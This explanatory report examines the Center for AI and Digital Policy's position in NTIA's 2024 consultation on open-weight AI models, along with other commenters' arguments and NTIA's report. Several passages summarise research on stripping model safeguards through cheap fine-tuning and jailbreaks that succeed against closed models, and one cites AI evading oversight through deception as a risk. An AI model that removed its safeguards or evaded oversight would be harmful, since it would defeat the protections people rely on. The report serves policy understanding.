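# The Center for AI and Digital Policy's 2024 comment to NTIA on AI models with widely available weights

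## The consultation and the organisation that answered it

In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, asked the public how government should treat powerful AI models that anyone can download. Companies, trade associations, university researchers and advocacy groups sent more than 300 comments. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a Washington nonprofit led by the lawyer Marc Rotenberg and the data ethicist Merve Hickok, submitted a comment that argued for safeguards and accountability on human-rights grounds. NTIA drew on the comments for a report to the President, which it published on 30 July 2024.

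### Model weights and what follows from releasing them

An AI model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output. The output depends on the model's weights, which are numbers, often billions of them. During training, an algorithm works through many examples and adjusts the weights step by step until the model behaves roughly as its developer wants. Training is the expensive part, and the Department of Commerce's *NTIA Solicits Comments on Open-Weight AI Models* points out that someone who has the finished weights does not need to train the model from scratch.

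Many developers keep their weights on their own servers. The public uses the model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests, and sees only the inputs and outputs. Other developers post the weights for anyone to download. A model released this way is called open-weight, whether or not the code and training data are released too. NTIA's *Background*, the chapter of the July 2024 report that explains the technology, lists three consequences of such a release: other people can modify the model, the developer can no longer control or monitor its use, and users can run it on their own machines.

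Modification often means fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller body of new data. A group might fine-tune a model on text in a language that the original developer neglected. Some techniques need no new data. Quantisation stores the weights at lower numerical precision, pruning removes some of them, and merging combines several models into one. Modifying a model generally takes much less skill, money and computing power than training a new one, and NTIA expected the gap to widen. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards, the measures meant to prevent a model from causing harm. Someone can train a model to stop refusing requests and then share the altered copy. Users can also get around a closed model's safeguards by "jailbreaking" it with cleverly worded prompts or sometimes by fine-tuning it through an API. NTIA still judged that open-weight models have significantly fewer such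 safeguards overall.

A developer who has released weights cannot see or moderate what users do with them, cut anyone off, or take the weights back. Hugging Face, a website that hosts models, can delete the files, but people who have already downloaded them can share them by other means. The French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7b over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party controls distribution. A restriction on availability is therefore most effective before release, and a government that waits for evidence of harm may act after copies have already spread. NTIA noted that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects how much a legal tool such as a takedown request can achieve.

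Running a model locally appeals to hospitals and banks because they can use it without sending patients' or customers' data to the developer. But the developer then has no record of the use, so misuse is harder to detect. A rule that let developers see what users do would reduce that privacy.

Some arrangements fall between closed and fully open release. A developer can give the weights only to vetted researchers, or release a model in stages and watch for problems before widening access. A licence can forbid certain uses, though NTIA described such terms as hard to enforce.

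### The order and the Request for Comment

President Biden assigned NTIA the subject in Executive Order 14110, which he signed on 30 October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. Section 4.6 of the order, printed in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), acknowledged that widely available weights can greatly help innovation but can also endanger security, for instance because people can strip out a model's safeguards. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to consult the public and send the President a report with policy recommendations. The Secretary had to act through the Assistant Secretary who heads NTIA and consult the Secretary of State. The public consultation had to cover the risks of people fine-tuning such models or removing their safeguards, the benefits for innovation and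 research (including safety research), and the voluntary, regulatory and international mechanisms that might manage both.

The mandate applied to "dual-use foundation models", and the order's definition of that term is demanding. The model must have learned from broad data, generally by self-supervision, meaning that it learns from the data itself without human labels. It must have at least tens of billions of parameters (the weights are parameters) and be applicable across a wide range of contexts. And it must perform at a high level, or be easy to modify so that it does, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or national public health or safety. The order offers three illustrations:

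- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks through automated discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities;
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

A model that meets these conditions falls within the definition even if its developer releases it with safeguards against the dangerous uses. This clause is important for open-weight models because users may be able to remove the safeguards.

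Neither the definition nor section 4.6 lists discrimination, loss of privacy or other injuries to rights, though the order's general principles include civil rights, privacy and civil liberties. From the text of the mandate alone, a commenter who wanted to discuss human rights might have been unsure whether the subject was in scope.

NTIA's Request for Comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), was a list of questions that anyone could answer in writing. It named equity and civil rights, as well as security, among the things that open weights could harm, and gave deliberate misuse, failures of oversight and "lack of clear accountability mechanisms" as possible causes. It also listed many possible benefits, including scientific research, competition, outside scrutiny of AI systems and tools for people resisting authoritarian governments.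 NTIA welcomed discussion of models that fell outside the executive order's definition of dual-use foundation models.

NTIA (2024) announced the Request for Comment on 21 February. The notice appeared in the Federal Register (2024) on 26 February and gave commenters thirty days, until 27 March, to respond. It asked nine questions, most of them with several parts. Commenters could answer any number of them and raise issues the questions did not cover.

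NTIA raised rights in its questions about both the risks (question 2) and the benefits (question 3) of open-weight models. Under risks, it asked whether these models could reduce equity in AI systems that affect people's rights and safety, in fields such as health care, education, criminal justice and housing. It also asked what privacy risks might result, and whether governments or others could use the weights in new ways to threaten human and civil rights, democracy, infrastructure or defence. Under benefits, it asked whether the ability to retrain a model could help advance equity, and whether the spread of these models could further or interfere with the enjoyment of human rights inside and outside the United States.

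Most of question 5 was about safety. NTIA asked which evaluations could reveal the risks of releasing a given model, and whether effective safeguards existed, or could exist, to keep weights from becoming available or to protect people if they did. It asked whether anyone could regain control of weights already in circulation, at what cost and how reliably. It also asked how to audit weights and which parts of a model an outside evaluator would need to see.

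The questions on accountability were more scattered, though most fell under question 7, on governance. NTIA asked who should lead, whether organisations that deploy an open-weight model should tell their users so, and what part the US government should play in setting metrics for risk or in supporting or restricting the availability of weights. It also asked whether hosting services such as Hugging Face and GitHub should carry models that fail certain safety standards, and who should write those standards. None of the nine questions directly addressed the plainest accountability problem, which is who answers for the harm when one party releases a model, a second strips its safeguards and a third uses it to hurt somebody. Commenters had to raise that under a broader question or under question 9, which was open to any other issue.

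### What a comment in the docket could do

The comments went into docket NTIA-2023-0009, the public file of the proceeding, which readers can find by its number on Regulations.gov, the federal government's website for public comments. NTIA told commenters that it would generally post their submissions unchanged and warned them to leave out anything confidential. In a notice of 5 April, NTIA (2024) reported 332 written comments. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC* gives 362, but NTIA repeated its own figure in the July report.

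The comments submitted to NTIA, and the report that drew on them, could not bind a developer, another agency or the President. NTIA advises the President on telecommunications and information policy, and its Request for Comment contained no draft regulation. In a rulemaking, by contrast, an agency must respond to significant comments, and a court may strike down the rule if it does not. *AI model openness is a question for the market, not regulators* (2024), the Reason Foundation's comment in the same proceeding, noted that NTIA is not a policymaking body and would issue only an advisory report.

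Commenters could hope to influence the text of NTIA's report to the President. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) describes its findings as based "in large part" on the comments and on the agency's other outreach, which included two public events. In the footnotes, NTIA cited commenters by name for points it used. It cited the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society groups, for the point that developers cannot rescind access to released weights, and Hugging Face for the ways in which copies spread.

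### The Center for AI and Digital Policy

CAIDP began in July 2020 as a project of the Michael Dukakis Institute, a think tank, according to *Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP)*, a profile on InfluenceWatch, a website that tracks advocacy groups. The Institute's own page, *Center for AI and Digital Policy*, supports that origin, and CAIDP lists a 2020 edition of its annual survey of national AI policies. CAIDP later became a separate nonprofit and obtained federal tax-exempt status on 20 December 2021. It describes its purpose as ensuring that AI and digital policies promote a "more fair, more just, and more accountable" society based on fundamental rights, democratic institutions and the rule of law. The Center for AI Policy is a different organisation, which filed its own comment, *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024).

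The annual survey, *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values*, assesses countries' AI policies and practices. CAIDP also trains people in AI policy, and its research groups draw on that training. *Spring 2024 Research Group* records more than 162 participants from 61 countries in autumn 2023. The organisation promotes several codes, including the Universal Guidelines for AI of 2018, the AI principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted in 2019, and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. It has also campaigned for binding law, particularly the European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights.

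Rotenberg, the founder and executive director, came to AI from privacy law. According to Georgetown Law, where he teaches privacy law, he co-founded the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a Washington advocacy group. He contributed to two of the codes that CAIDP promotes. He helped draft the Universal Guidelines, according to CAIDP's *Fall 2025 Research Group*, and worked on the OECD principles as a member of the OECD's expert group, according to the American Law Institute's *Marc Rotenberg* profile.

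Hickok was CAIDP's president and research director in spring 2024. She founded AIethicist, lectures on data ethics at the University of Michigan's School of Information, and has written a book on how governments buy AI systems. On 8 March 2023 she told a House hearing that the United States lacked the guardrails, laws, public education and government expertise to manage the consequences of rapid technological change. CAIDP still features the statement on its website.

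When NTIA opened its consultation on model weights, CAIDP had been sending statements to governments for three years. The earliest on CAIDP's list date from February 2021, and one of them concerned the draft final report of the US National Security Commission on AI. In 2023 CAIDP filed complaints with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, about OpenAI and about the video-call company Zoom. On 12 June 2023 it also submitted comments to NTIA's earlier consultation on AI accountability.

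## What CAIDP asked for and why

A search did not find the text of CAIDP's 2024 comment on open-weight models or confirm that CAIDP filed one. The comment's date, length and signatories are also unconfirmed. CAIDP's own list of its statements does not include the comment, but the list is incomplete, since it omits a submission that NIST, the federal standards institute, recorded from CAIDP on 2 February 2024. It is unknown whether CAIDP asked NTIA for limits on releasing weights, conditions on release, or neither. CAIDP's other texts are evidence only of its general position on AI.

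### The 2023 recommendations

The closest guide is CAIDP's *NTIA Request for Comment* (2023), a web page summarising its 12 June 2023 comment to NTIA's inquiry into AI accountability. That inquiry covered AI in general, and the summary does not mention model weights.

CAIDP's first recommendation is that companies should not release AI products that are not safe, though the summary does not define "safe". CAIDP cited President Biden, who had said at least twice that technology companies must make sure their products are safe before making them public.

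CAIDP also wanted mandatory impact assessments, audits and certifications "throughout the AI lifecycle", so the checks would continue once a system was in use. The group intended them to make systems transparent and traceable, and to let people contest the results. The summary does not specify who would carry them out. It describes the harm to be prevented broadly, as damage to fundamental rights, democratic values and the rule of law. It cites the Universal Guidelines for AI, the OECD principles and UNESCO's recommendation as sources of best practice.

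CAIDP addressed its remaining recommendations to government. It asked for legal standards and for US support for a comprehensive international treaty covering both public bodies and companies. In more specific advice to other commenters on the same page, it called for federal legislation based on the Universal Guidelines and for support for the Council of Europe's treaty.

Put together, CAIDP's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

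1. Companies are responsible for making AI products safe before the public gets them.
2. Accountability must protect fundamental rights, democratic values and the rule of law.
3. Accountability mechanisms have no meaningful effect without clearly defined legal standards and enforceable remedies.
4. The United States has no legal framework for AI safeguards.
5. It should therefore enact one, with mandatory assessments and audits, and support a binding treaty.

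The argument depends mostly on the third and fourth premises, and the fourth is open to dispute. In April 2023 four federal agencies issued a joint statement on enforcement against discrimination and bias in automated systems, which suggests that existing law already reached some of the harm. CAIDP had a partial answer in its 2023 survey of national AI policies, where it criticized the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for failing to act on several pending complaints about commercial AI. A remedy does little for the person harmed if the agency does not use it, but that supports better enforcement as much as it supports a new statute.

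### Answering for a model after its release

CAIDP's first recommendation would place a condition on the release of open-weight models. Its strictness depends on what the developer has to show. A model that is safe enough with its safeguards might be dangerous without them, and removing them can be cheap. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) cites research that put the cost of removing the safety features from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B at under $200. If "safe" means safe even after the safeguards are removed, the condition could work as a ban on releasing the weights of the most capable models. CAIDP's 2023 summary does not specify whether a model must be safe without its safeguards.

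CAIDP's advice to commenters quoted the Universal Guidelines' clause on assessment and accountability, which allows an institution to deploy an AI system only after an "adequate evaluation" of the system's purpose, benefits and risks. A developer can do at least some of this evaluation before it posts the weights, while it still controls them. Purpose is harder to evaluate because people who download a general-purpose model choose their own uses for it.

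The clause continues, "Institutions must be responsible for decisions made by an AI system." This wording fits the organisation that uses a model better than the developer that released it. Two other texts that CAIDP quoted divide responsibility more explicitly. The OECD's accountability principle ties each party's duty to its role and the context, and the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights calls for notices that identify both the designer of each component and the entity using the system.

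Suppose a hospital fine-tunes an open-weight model to help decide which patients a doctor should see first. Under this approach, the developer is responsible for its evaluation of the original model, and the hospital is responsible for its changes and for how it uses the result. A harmed patient could pursue two named organisations. The developer does not need to monitor the hospital's computers, since a court can hold a company liable for a careless release even if it had no control over what happened later. The law would still have to say how far down the chain that liability extends.

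The approach works much less well when the user is anonymous. Someone who strips a model's safeguards at home and makes fake intimate images of a neighbour is unlikely to publish a notice or commission an audit, and by then the developer can no longer intervene. NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024), the report from its 2023 inquiry, says that accountable parties must be able to assure others that their systems deserve trust, and "face consequences when they are not" trustworthy. The developer could give that assurance before release, but there would be consequences only if the victim found the user or persuaded a court that the developer should have foreseen the misuse. CAIDP's summary and its advice to commenters do not address this case.

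Remedies that suit a closed model also would not always work for an open-weight one. OpenAI, the subject of one of CAIDP's 2023 complaints to the FTC, keeps its leading models closed. An order to suspend or change such a model affects everyone who uses it through the company. The FTC has also required companies to delete AI models, but such an order against an open-weight developer would not remove the copies on other people's machines. The check before release is therefore more important for open-weight models than for closed ones, and it is the part of CAIDP's general position that applies most easily to open weights.

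### Statements during and after the consultation

On 1 March 2024, while NTIA's consultation was open, CAIDP wrote to the UK's data-protection regulator about the lawful basis for scraping the web to train generative models. It sent comments on AI risks to the OECD on 1 October 2024 and recommendations for a national AI plan to the White House on 15 March 2025. The titles of these submissions do not show a position on open weights. On 13 May 2025 CAIDP urged the National Association of Attorneys General to oppose federal preemption of state AI regulation and enforcement, which is consistent with its earlier insistence on enforceable law.

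## Where other commenters disagreed

CAIDP's general position puts the burden on companies, which it says should not release a product unless it is safe. Many of the organisations that commented to NTIA in March 2024 instead wanted the government to show evidence of harm before restricting open-weight models. The two sides disagreed about how to measure the harm, whether open weights make it easier to hold anyone accountable, and who should bear the legal duties.

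### The baseline for measuring risk

Much of the case against restrictions relied on marginal risk, the risk that releasing weights adds to what closed models and existing technologies already pose. The fullest account of the idea came from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a paper dated one day after NTIA's notice appeared in the Federal Register. Their framework has six steps. One of their worked examples is the making of sexual images of real people without consent:

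1. Identify the threat and who would carry it out. Here the offenders are individuals or online groups, and they target public figures or people they know.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. People had long altered photographs in Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had used older techniques to make more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
3. Describe the existing defences. Social media platforms can remove the images, and a nonprofit called Stop NCII coordinates takedowns across them.
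4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. Users had fine-tuned open models to depict particular people, and a non-expert can use such a model more easily than Photoshop.
5. Ask how hard it is to defend against the added risk. Many image models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can realistically stop them from spreading, but a crackdown on versions tailored to this abuse is feasible.
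6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. People will go on misusing the models already in circulation, even if later ones have robust safeguards.

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable in this case but low for the automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, partly because defenders can use the same tools and partly because they knew of no evidence that attackers had succeeded with open models. They based the low rating on the models of early 2024 and assumed that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attackers and defenders, so anyone relying on it now would need to reassess the risk.

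The paper also reviewed seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found every analysis incomplete except the one on child sexual abuse material. Kapoor and colleagues cautioned that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily flawed. Several of them then joined a comment from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI, 2024), which argued that, outside child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, government should not impose substantive requirements on developers without substantial empirical evidence.

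That rule assigns the burden of proof, which the framework does not do. Limited research favours release if government must prove harm, but counts against it if the developer must prove safety, as CAIDP's 2023 recommendation implies.

Biological weapons were the hardest case. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a nonprofit that works on civil rights and liberties in digital technology, considered the danger unproven. CDT (2024) cited two exercises in which teams role-played planning a biological attack, some with a language model and some with only the internet. In one, the research organisation RAND found no statistically significant difference in the quality of the plans. In the other, OpenAI tested GPT-4 and found mild improvements on two of five measures, neither statistically significant. CDT added that the main obstacles to such an attack appear to be materials and logistics.

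Neither exercise rules out a small effect, and both tested models that are now old. The Center for Health Security's *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) advised the government to consider whether narrow export controls on models with worrying biological capabilities might be justified in the future.

Counting comments also overstates how independent the support for marginal risk was. Public Knowledge, a technology-policy advocacy group, described a "growing consensus" behind the approach, but its evidence was the Kapoor paper and a joint letter it had signed. Two of the paper's 25 authors worked at CDT.

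The framework covers only deliberate misuse. An employer that buys a biased hiring tool usually intends no harm, so discrimination falls outside it. CDT applied the framework's comparison to civil rights anyway. It found that none of the harms was unique to open models and that researchers had already documented many of them in closed ones, which suggested that open models added little risk.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Center for American Progress, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and the National Fair Housing Alliance drew a different conclusion from the same overlap between open and closed systems. Their *Coalition Comments to NTIA on Open-Source AI Systems* (2024) argued that open systems can cause the same harms as closed ones and so should not be automatically exempt from basic protections. It cited a recently settled lawsuit over a property company's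 chatbot that allegedly turned away people who pay rent with housing vouchers. If that chatbot had run on an open-weight model, and a closed model would have rejected the same tenants, the marginal risk would be zero, but the tenants would still have lost the home and would have just as strong a claim to a remedy.

The two positions are partly compatible. Marginal risk helps decide whether open weights need a special rule, but not what the owner of any system owes to the people it harms. CDT itself wanted robust enforcement of civil rights law. CAIDP's 2023 summary is closer to the coalition's position because its recommendations cover AI in general and don't compare open and closed models.

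Better evidence could settle much of the argument about misuse. Researchers could give similar groups an open model, a closed model or only a search engine, and repeat the test with each new generation of models. Records of real incidents would also have to include which model the offender used. But evidence can't settle whether people deserve a remedy for an injury that a closed model would also have caused, because that is a question about rights.

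### Whether openness helps accountability

CDT argued that outsiders can examine a model properly only if they have its weights. Without them, an auditor can only send the model inputs and study the outputs, which is called a "black-box" audit. Small changes in wording can alter the results, and the auditor may miss whole parts of the system. With the weights, an auditor can search for failures more systematically and trace which part of an input most affected a decision.

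One of CDT's examples was a March 2024 study of dialect, which found that GPT-4, a closed model, was more likely to suggest a death sentence for defendants whose statements were in African American English than for those whose statements were in Standard American English. The researchers could not run all their tests on GPT-4 because one needed the probabilities of many possible words, and OpenAI's interface gave only the top five. The study shows that more access would have helped, but also that black-box testing can expose a serious bias.

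Closed developers also control who tests their models. CDT cited an open letter in which more than 300 researchers complained that AI companies had suspended researchers' accounts and changed their terms of service to deter some evaluations. Developers can't cut off access this way once a researcher has downloaded the weights.

Garcia, Bergmayer and Phillips (2024), in *Comments of Public Knowledge*, went further, arguing that because closed models faced no binding testing or accountability standards, openness was "the sole mechanism for any level of publicly accountable transparency". But they compared releasing weights alone to freeware, a finished program that people can run without seeing its source code. They thought real openness also required documentation, code and at least detailed information about the training data.

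The civil rights coalition agreed that openness could help auditors, but distrusted the label "open". It quoted researchers who said that some systems described as open offer "little more than an API", and warned that large developers might benefit from outsiders' work and later withdraw their commitment to openness. It wanted NTIA to specify which components of a system were available, and whether people could inspect, reuse and build on them.

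Two of the coalition's examples show why weights may not be enough. The federal Bureau of Prisons uses a tool called PATTERN to predict whether a person will reoffend. Its developers trained it on rearrests and returns to custody, which partly reflect where police make arrests. A Pennsylvania county's tool for deciding which families to investigate relied on government databases that over-represent families with more official contact. To find either problem, an investigator needs to know what the data measured and where it came from, which can't be read from a file of weights.

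All these arguments concern scrutiny of developers, which is a separate problem from holding users to account. In a speech during the consultation, the head of NTIA said that open weights could make it harder to hold people to account for using these systems to cause harm. CDT accepted that developers' loss of control over users was relevant to safety.

CDT cited evidence that closed models were not secure either. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama 2, an open-weight model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed one, on fewer than 100 harmful examples, and the safeguards of both largely failed. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo for innocent purposes also made it noticeably more likely to give harmful answers. In other studies CDT cited, researchers got past the safeguards of closed GPT models in roughly 75 to 95% of attempts. All these results concern models released before the consultation closed,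 so they are a poor guide to how reliable current safeguards are.

Open and closed models differed more clearly in what a company could do after a failure. When people used a Microsoft image tool to make fake sexual pictures of the singer Taylor Swift, Microsoft changed its filters. ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company, blocked the user behind robocalls that imitated President Biden. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but CDT noted that malicious users have a reason to keep the old one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, warned that even with closed models, attackers may find ways around safeguards more easily than companies can block them.

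Openness makes it easier to find a model's faults but harder to stop a particular person from exploiting them. CAIDP's 2023 summary does not compare this benefit with this risk or specify whether auditors need the weights. Researchers could test whether they do by planting known faults in a model and giving auditing teams different levels of access, from an API alone to the weights with the training data. To learn whether scrutiny leads to accountability, researchers would also have to track how often published findings resulted in a correction, a penalty or compensation.

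### Who should carry the duties

The Center for AI Policy recommended that the government prevent the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available, and that it develop better ways to forecast when highly capable AI might arrive. Better forecasts would help the government act before release, which is irreversible. In its July report, NTIA recorded arguments that such restrictions might make biological weapons harder to develop and might stop rival countries from building on American models.

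Castro (2024), writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposes restrictions on open-weight models, compared them to the US export controls on strong encryption in the 1990s. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann published Pretty Good Privacy, a free program whose encryption was stronger than the export rules allowed. The government investigated him but eventually dropped the case. Castro wrote that officials eventually realized the controls hurt American businesses and users without keeping encryption from criminals. He wanted the government to regulate high-risk uses instead. For example, the Department of Transportation could write safety rules for self-driving cars without regulating every image-recognition model.

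The comparison with encryption is strongest in showing that copies cross borders. It is weaker on the balance of harm, because encryption mainly protects the people who use it, while a model that substantially helped someone make a pathogen would endanger everyone else. Castro answered that government can usually act closer to the harmful behaviour. For biological weapons, that could mean screening orders for synthetic DNA, which CDT also favoured.

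Any restriction on release also depends on the gap between open and closed models. *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (Withers, 2024), a submission from the Center for a New American Security, suggested that rising costs and secrecy might lengthen the delay before comparable open-weight models appeared. A long delay would give governments time to study a dangerous capability in closed models and prepare for its spread. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones. A purely American restriction would therefore miss the strongest open-weight models. CDT had already noted in March 2024 that Llama 2 was the only American model with more than 35 billion parameters on a leading ranking of open models. NTIA's test for future action includes monitoring the difference in capabilities between open and closed models.

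CDT also argued that a court would probably treat a government licence requirement for publishing weights as a prior restraint, a restriction on speech before publication that American courts presume to be unconstitutional. It relied on encryption cases from around 2000 in which appeals courts treated source code as protected speech, though one of those courts later withdrew its opinion. CDT acknowledged that weights differ from code because people cannot read them directly.

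How far the objection applies to CAIDP's 2023 recommendations would depend on how Congress put them into law. A licensing system would be the most vulnerable to it. CDT thought that liability after release would be less vulnerable, and that mandatory assessments would hold up better if they covered a model's functions rather than the opinions or information it may express.

Public Knowledge proposed a scheme based on liability. The developer of an open model could submit it for testing and certification before release. If the model passed, the developer would face lenient rules like those that have long protected software companies. A developer could also release the model without certification, but would then be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable harm, so a victim would not have to prove carelessness. Garcia and colleagues wanted duties to grow with a developer's resources and the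 risks of its product, and to weigh more heavily on closed systems.

This proposal is the closest of those here to CAIDP's call for audits and certification, although CAIDP wanted them to be mandatory. Stanford HAI identified the main drawback, which is that liability for what others do with a model could discourage open developers because they cannot easily control that risk. A certificate would reduce the threat of liability only for developers who could afford the testing.

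The case for placing duties on deployers is stronger when the harm is discrimination. CDT cited research finding no correlation between measures of bias inside a model and bias in the applications built on it. Fine-tuning can also bring back bias that the original developer had suppressed. If those findings hold generally, a model could pass its pre-release tests and still discriminate once a landlord or lender adapts it. CDT therefore expected that enforcing laws such as the Fair Housing Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act at the point of use would be critical.

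The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and its partners wanted developers to bear more responsibility, sharing with deployers the duty to make sure that a system works and is not biased. For example, an employer that screens applicants with an open model and the vendor that fine-tuned it for that purpose would both have to audit it and submit to independent audits. The coalition said the original developer's duties should fit its role. It also wanted audits before and after deployment, and wanted systems discontinued if their risks could not be reduced to an acceptable level.

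Judging by its own texts, CAIDP is closest to the coalition here, since it also favours continuing checks and shared responsibility. Its position would be close to the Center for AI Policy's only on the strictest reading of its rule against unsafe products.

To settle who should prevent discrimination, regulators could check whether bias tests on a model before release predict discrimination by the companies that later use it. If the tests do not predict it, most of the duty belongs with deployers. On weapons and cyberattacks, regulators mainly need to know how much harm a delay in release prevents when comparable foreign models are already available. The courts must decide whether weights count as speech.

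## How NTIA's report treated rights and accountability

On 30 July 2024 NTIA advised the President not to restrict the release of open weights for the time being. It judged the evidence insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. In practice this put the burden of proof on the government, whereas CAIDP's 2023 position had put it on companies. Developers could go on releasing weights until officials had what NTIA called "significant evidence of risk".

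Supporters of open models tended to stress the lack of evidence for restrictions. Nick Garcia of Public Knowledge, for example, said that NTIA had correctly concluded that "many of the purported justifications" for them lacked concrete evidence. But NTIA also thought the evidence too weak to rule restrictions out, and kept them as a later option. A commentary in Tech Policy Press called this a "more sober approach" than planning for an apocalypse and emphasised that monitoring would need investment in staff and infrastructure.

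### Three options and the one NTIA chose

NTIA considered restricting open weights, monitoring them, and accepting or promoting them. Restriction could mean export controls, licences, mandatory staged release or a ban on posting weights. It might keep dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them, but it would also make models harder for outsiders to examine and slow research on safety and bias. The risk would remain if other countries kept releasing similar models.

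The government could instead leave the matter to the market, or promote openness with subsidies and procurement rules. This would burden developers least, but NTIA expected that it would make officials less able to understand and prepare for the risks.

NTIA chose monitoring, with the option of stepping in later. It described a cycle of three steps:

1. Collect evidence. The government would support research, test and audit models, and keep a portfolio of possible harms. Each harm would have indicators to watch, a threshold for each indicator and a set of possible responses.
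2. Evaluate the evidence. Officials would compare the indicators with the thresholds. They would also track the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining a capability and an open-weight model matching it.
3. Act on the evaluation. If an indicator crossed its threshold and the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits, the government could restrict access to models or intervene elsewhere, for example by limiting access to dangerous materials.

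Commenters disagreed about the length of the runway. The Center for AI Policy estimated about 18 months and the company Unlearn.AI estimated six months to a year, while Meta thought a general estimate was impossible. In late 2026 the runway is some months, which leaves Congress little time to pass a law between the first warning and the release.

An appendix shows how officials might make a decision, using the risk that a model helps someone build a weapon. They would look at how much training the person would need and how hard the materials would be to get. If someone with a specialised master's degree could succeed with legally unrestricted supplies, officials would consider restricting certain models or the materials. If the task took a doctorate and heavily regulated supplies, they would take no action.

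NTIA gave no such example for an injury to rights, although it listed measurements of racial bias among the possible indicators. Setting the threshold would be the hard part, because officials applying NTIA's rule for acting would have to weigh marginal risks against marginal benefits. They would have to decide at what level discrimination against some people outweighs the benefits to others.

The plan also depended on skills and staff the government did not have. NTIA acknowledged that the United States could not yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively.

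### The marginal-risk test

The case for a restriction rested on marginal risk. NTIA borrowed the idea from Kapoor and colleagues and made the test stricter. Under its version, a harm has to be greater in each of three comparisons:

- **With closed models.** Dual-use foundation models with open weights must pose more of the risk than those with closed weights.
- **With other technology.** Dual-use foundation models must pose more of it than products such as search engines, and more than AI models outside the definition, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters.
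- **With models already released.** Future open-weight models must add to the risk from those that people can already download. NTIA thought this comparison mattered most for limits on release, which cannot recall old copies.

Benefits have to pass the same comparisons before they count in favour of openness.

Suppose a bank uses a large open-weight model to help screen loan applications, and the model marks down applicants from one ethnic group. If a closed model would mark them down just as much, the harm doesn't count under the comparison with closed models, no matter how many people are denied loans.

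NTIA considered how open weights could raise or lower the risk of bias. Fine-tuning can undo a developer's measures against bias, and an organisation can put an open-weight model into a system that affects people's rights, with little oversight and no means of monitoring the results. Open weights also allow more researchers to look for bias, which NTIA linked to the civil rights community's long history of collaborative testing. It concluded that more research was needed to tell whether open-weight models substantially change the risk.

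However, NTIA found, as Kapoor and colleagues had, that open-weight models had increased the harm from non-consensual intimate images relative to both closed models and older technology.

The images therefore pass the comparisons with closed models and photo editing, but fail the comparison with smaller AI models because offenders use those. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open-weight image generator that people have adapted for abuse, has 860 million parameters. In July 2024, no open-weight image generator had more than 10 billion. The images would probably also fail the comparison with models already released, which can make them too.

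NTIA nevertheless called the images an increase in marginal risk. In that passage it used the simpler comparison from Kapoor and colleagues and left out part of its own test. It did recognise that a restriction written around the size threshold would miss these images. Some of the strongest evidence of harm from open weights thus concerned models outside the class the President had asked about.

Size was also becoming a poor guide to capability. Meta's Llama 3 8B is too small to meet the executive order's definition, but it outperformed Llama 2 70B, which does meet it, on several benchmarks. NTIA advised the government to consider more than parameter counts when deciding what to monitor, including a model's training data, its tested abilities and how many people use it or are affected by it.

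### Harms outside the test

NTIA warned against reading too much into a low marginal risk. It wrote that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model, and that the government should manage the risks of both. But its task was to assess measures aimed at open weights, and it said that whether and how regulation applies at other levels of the AI industry was "beyond the scope of this Report". The rejected loan applicant's case is therefore not part of the argument for restricting weights, and the recommendations offer her no new protection elsewhere.

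Comparing each new model with those already released can also miss risk that builds up gradually. If each model makes some form of abuse slightly easier, no single release may add enough risk to justify a restriction, even when the tenth model is far more dangerous than the first. The thresholds in the weapons example partly avoid this because they depend on how accessible the weapon has become, regardless of what the previous model could do. But before acting, officials would still have to show that the marginal risks substantially outweighed the benefits, which requires a comparison with earlier models.

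### Civil rights law, audits and testing

NTIA relied mainly on existing law to address discrimination. Companies that use tools built on open-weight models are subject to the same federal civil rights laws as companies that use closed ones. NTIA also cited the 2023 joint statement in which enforcement agencies said their powers extended to AI. These laws cover the bank in the example, but they do less to help an applicant who never learns that a model was used in rejecting her. NTIA did not recommend a requirement to tell her.

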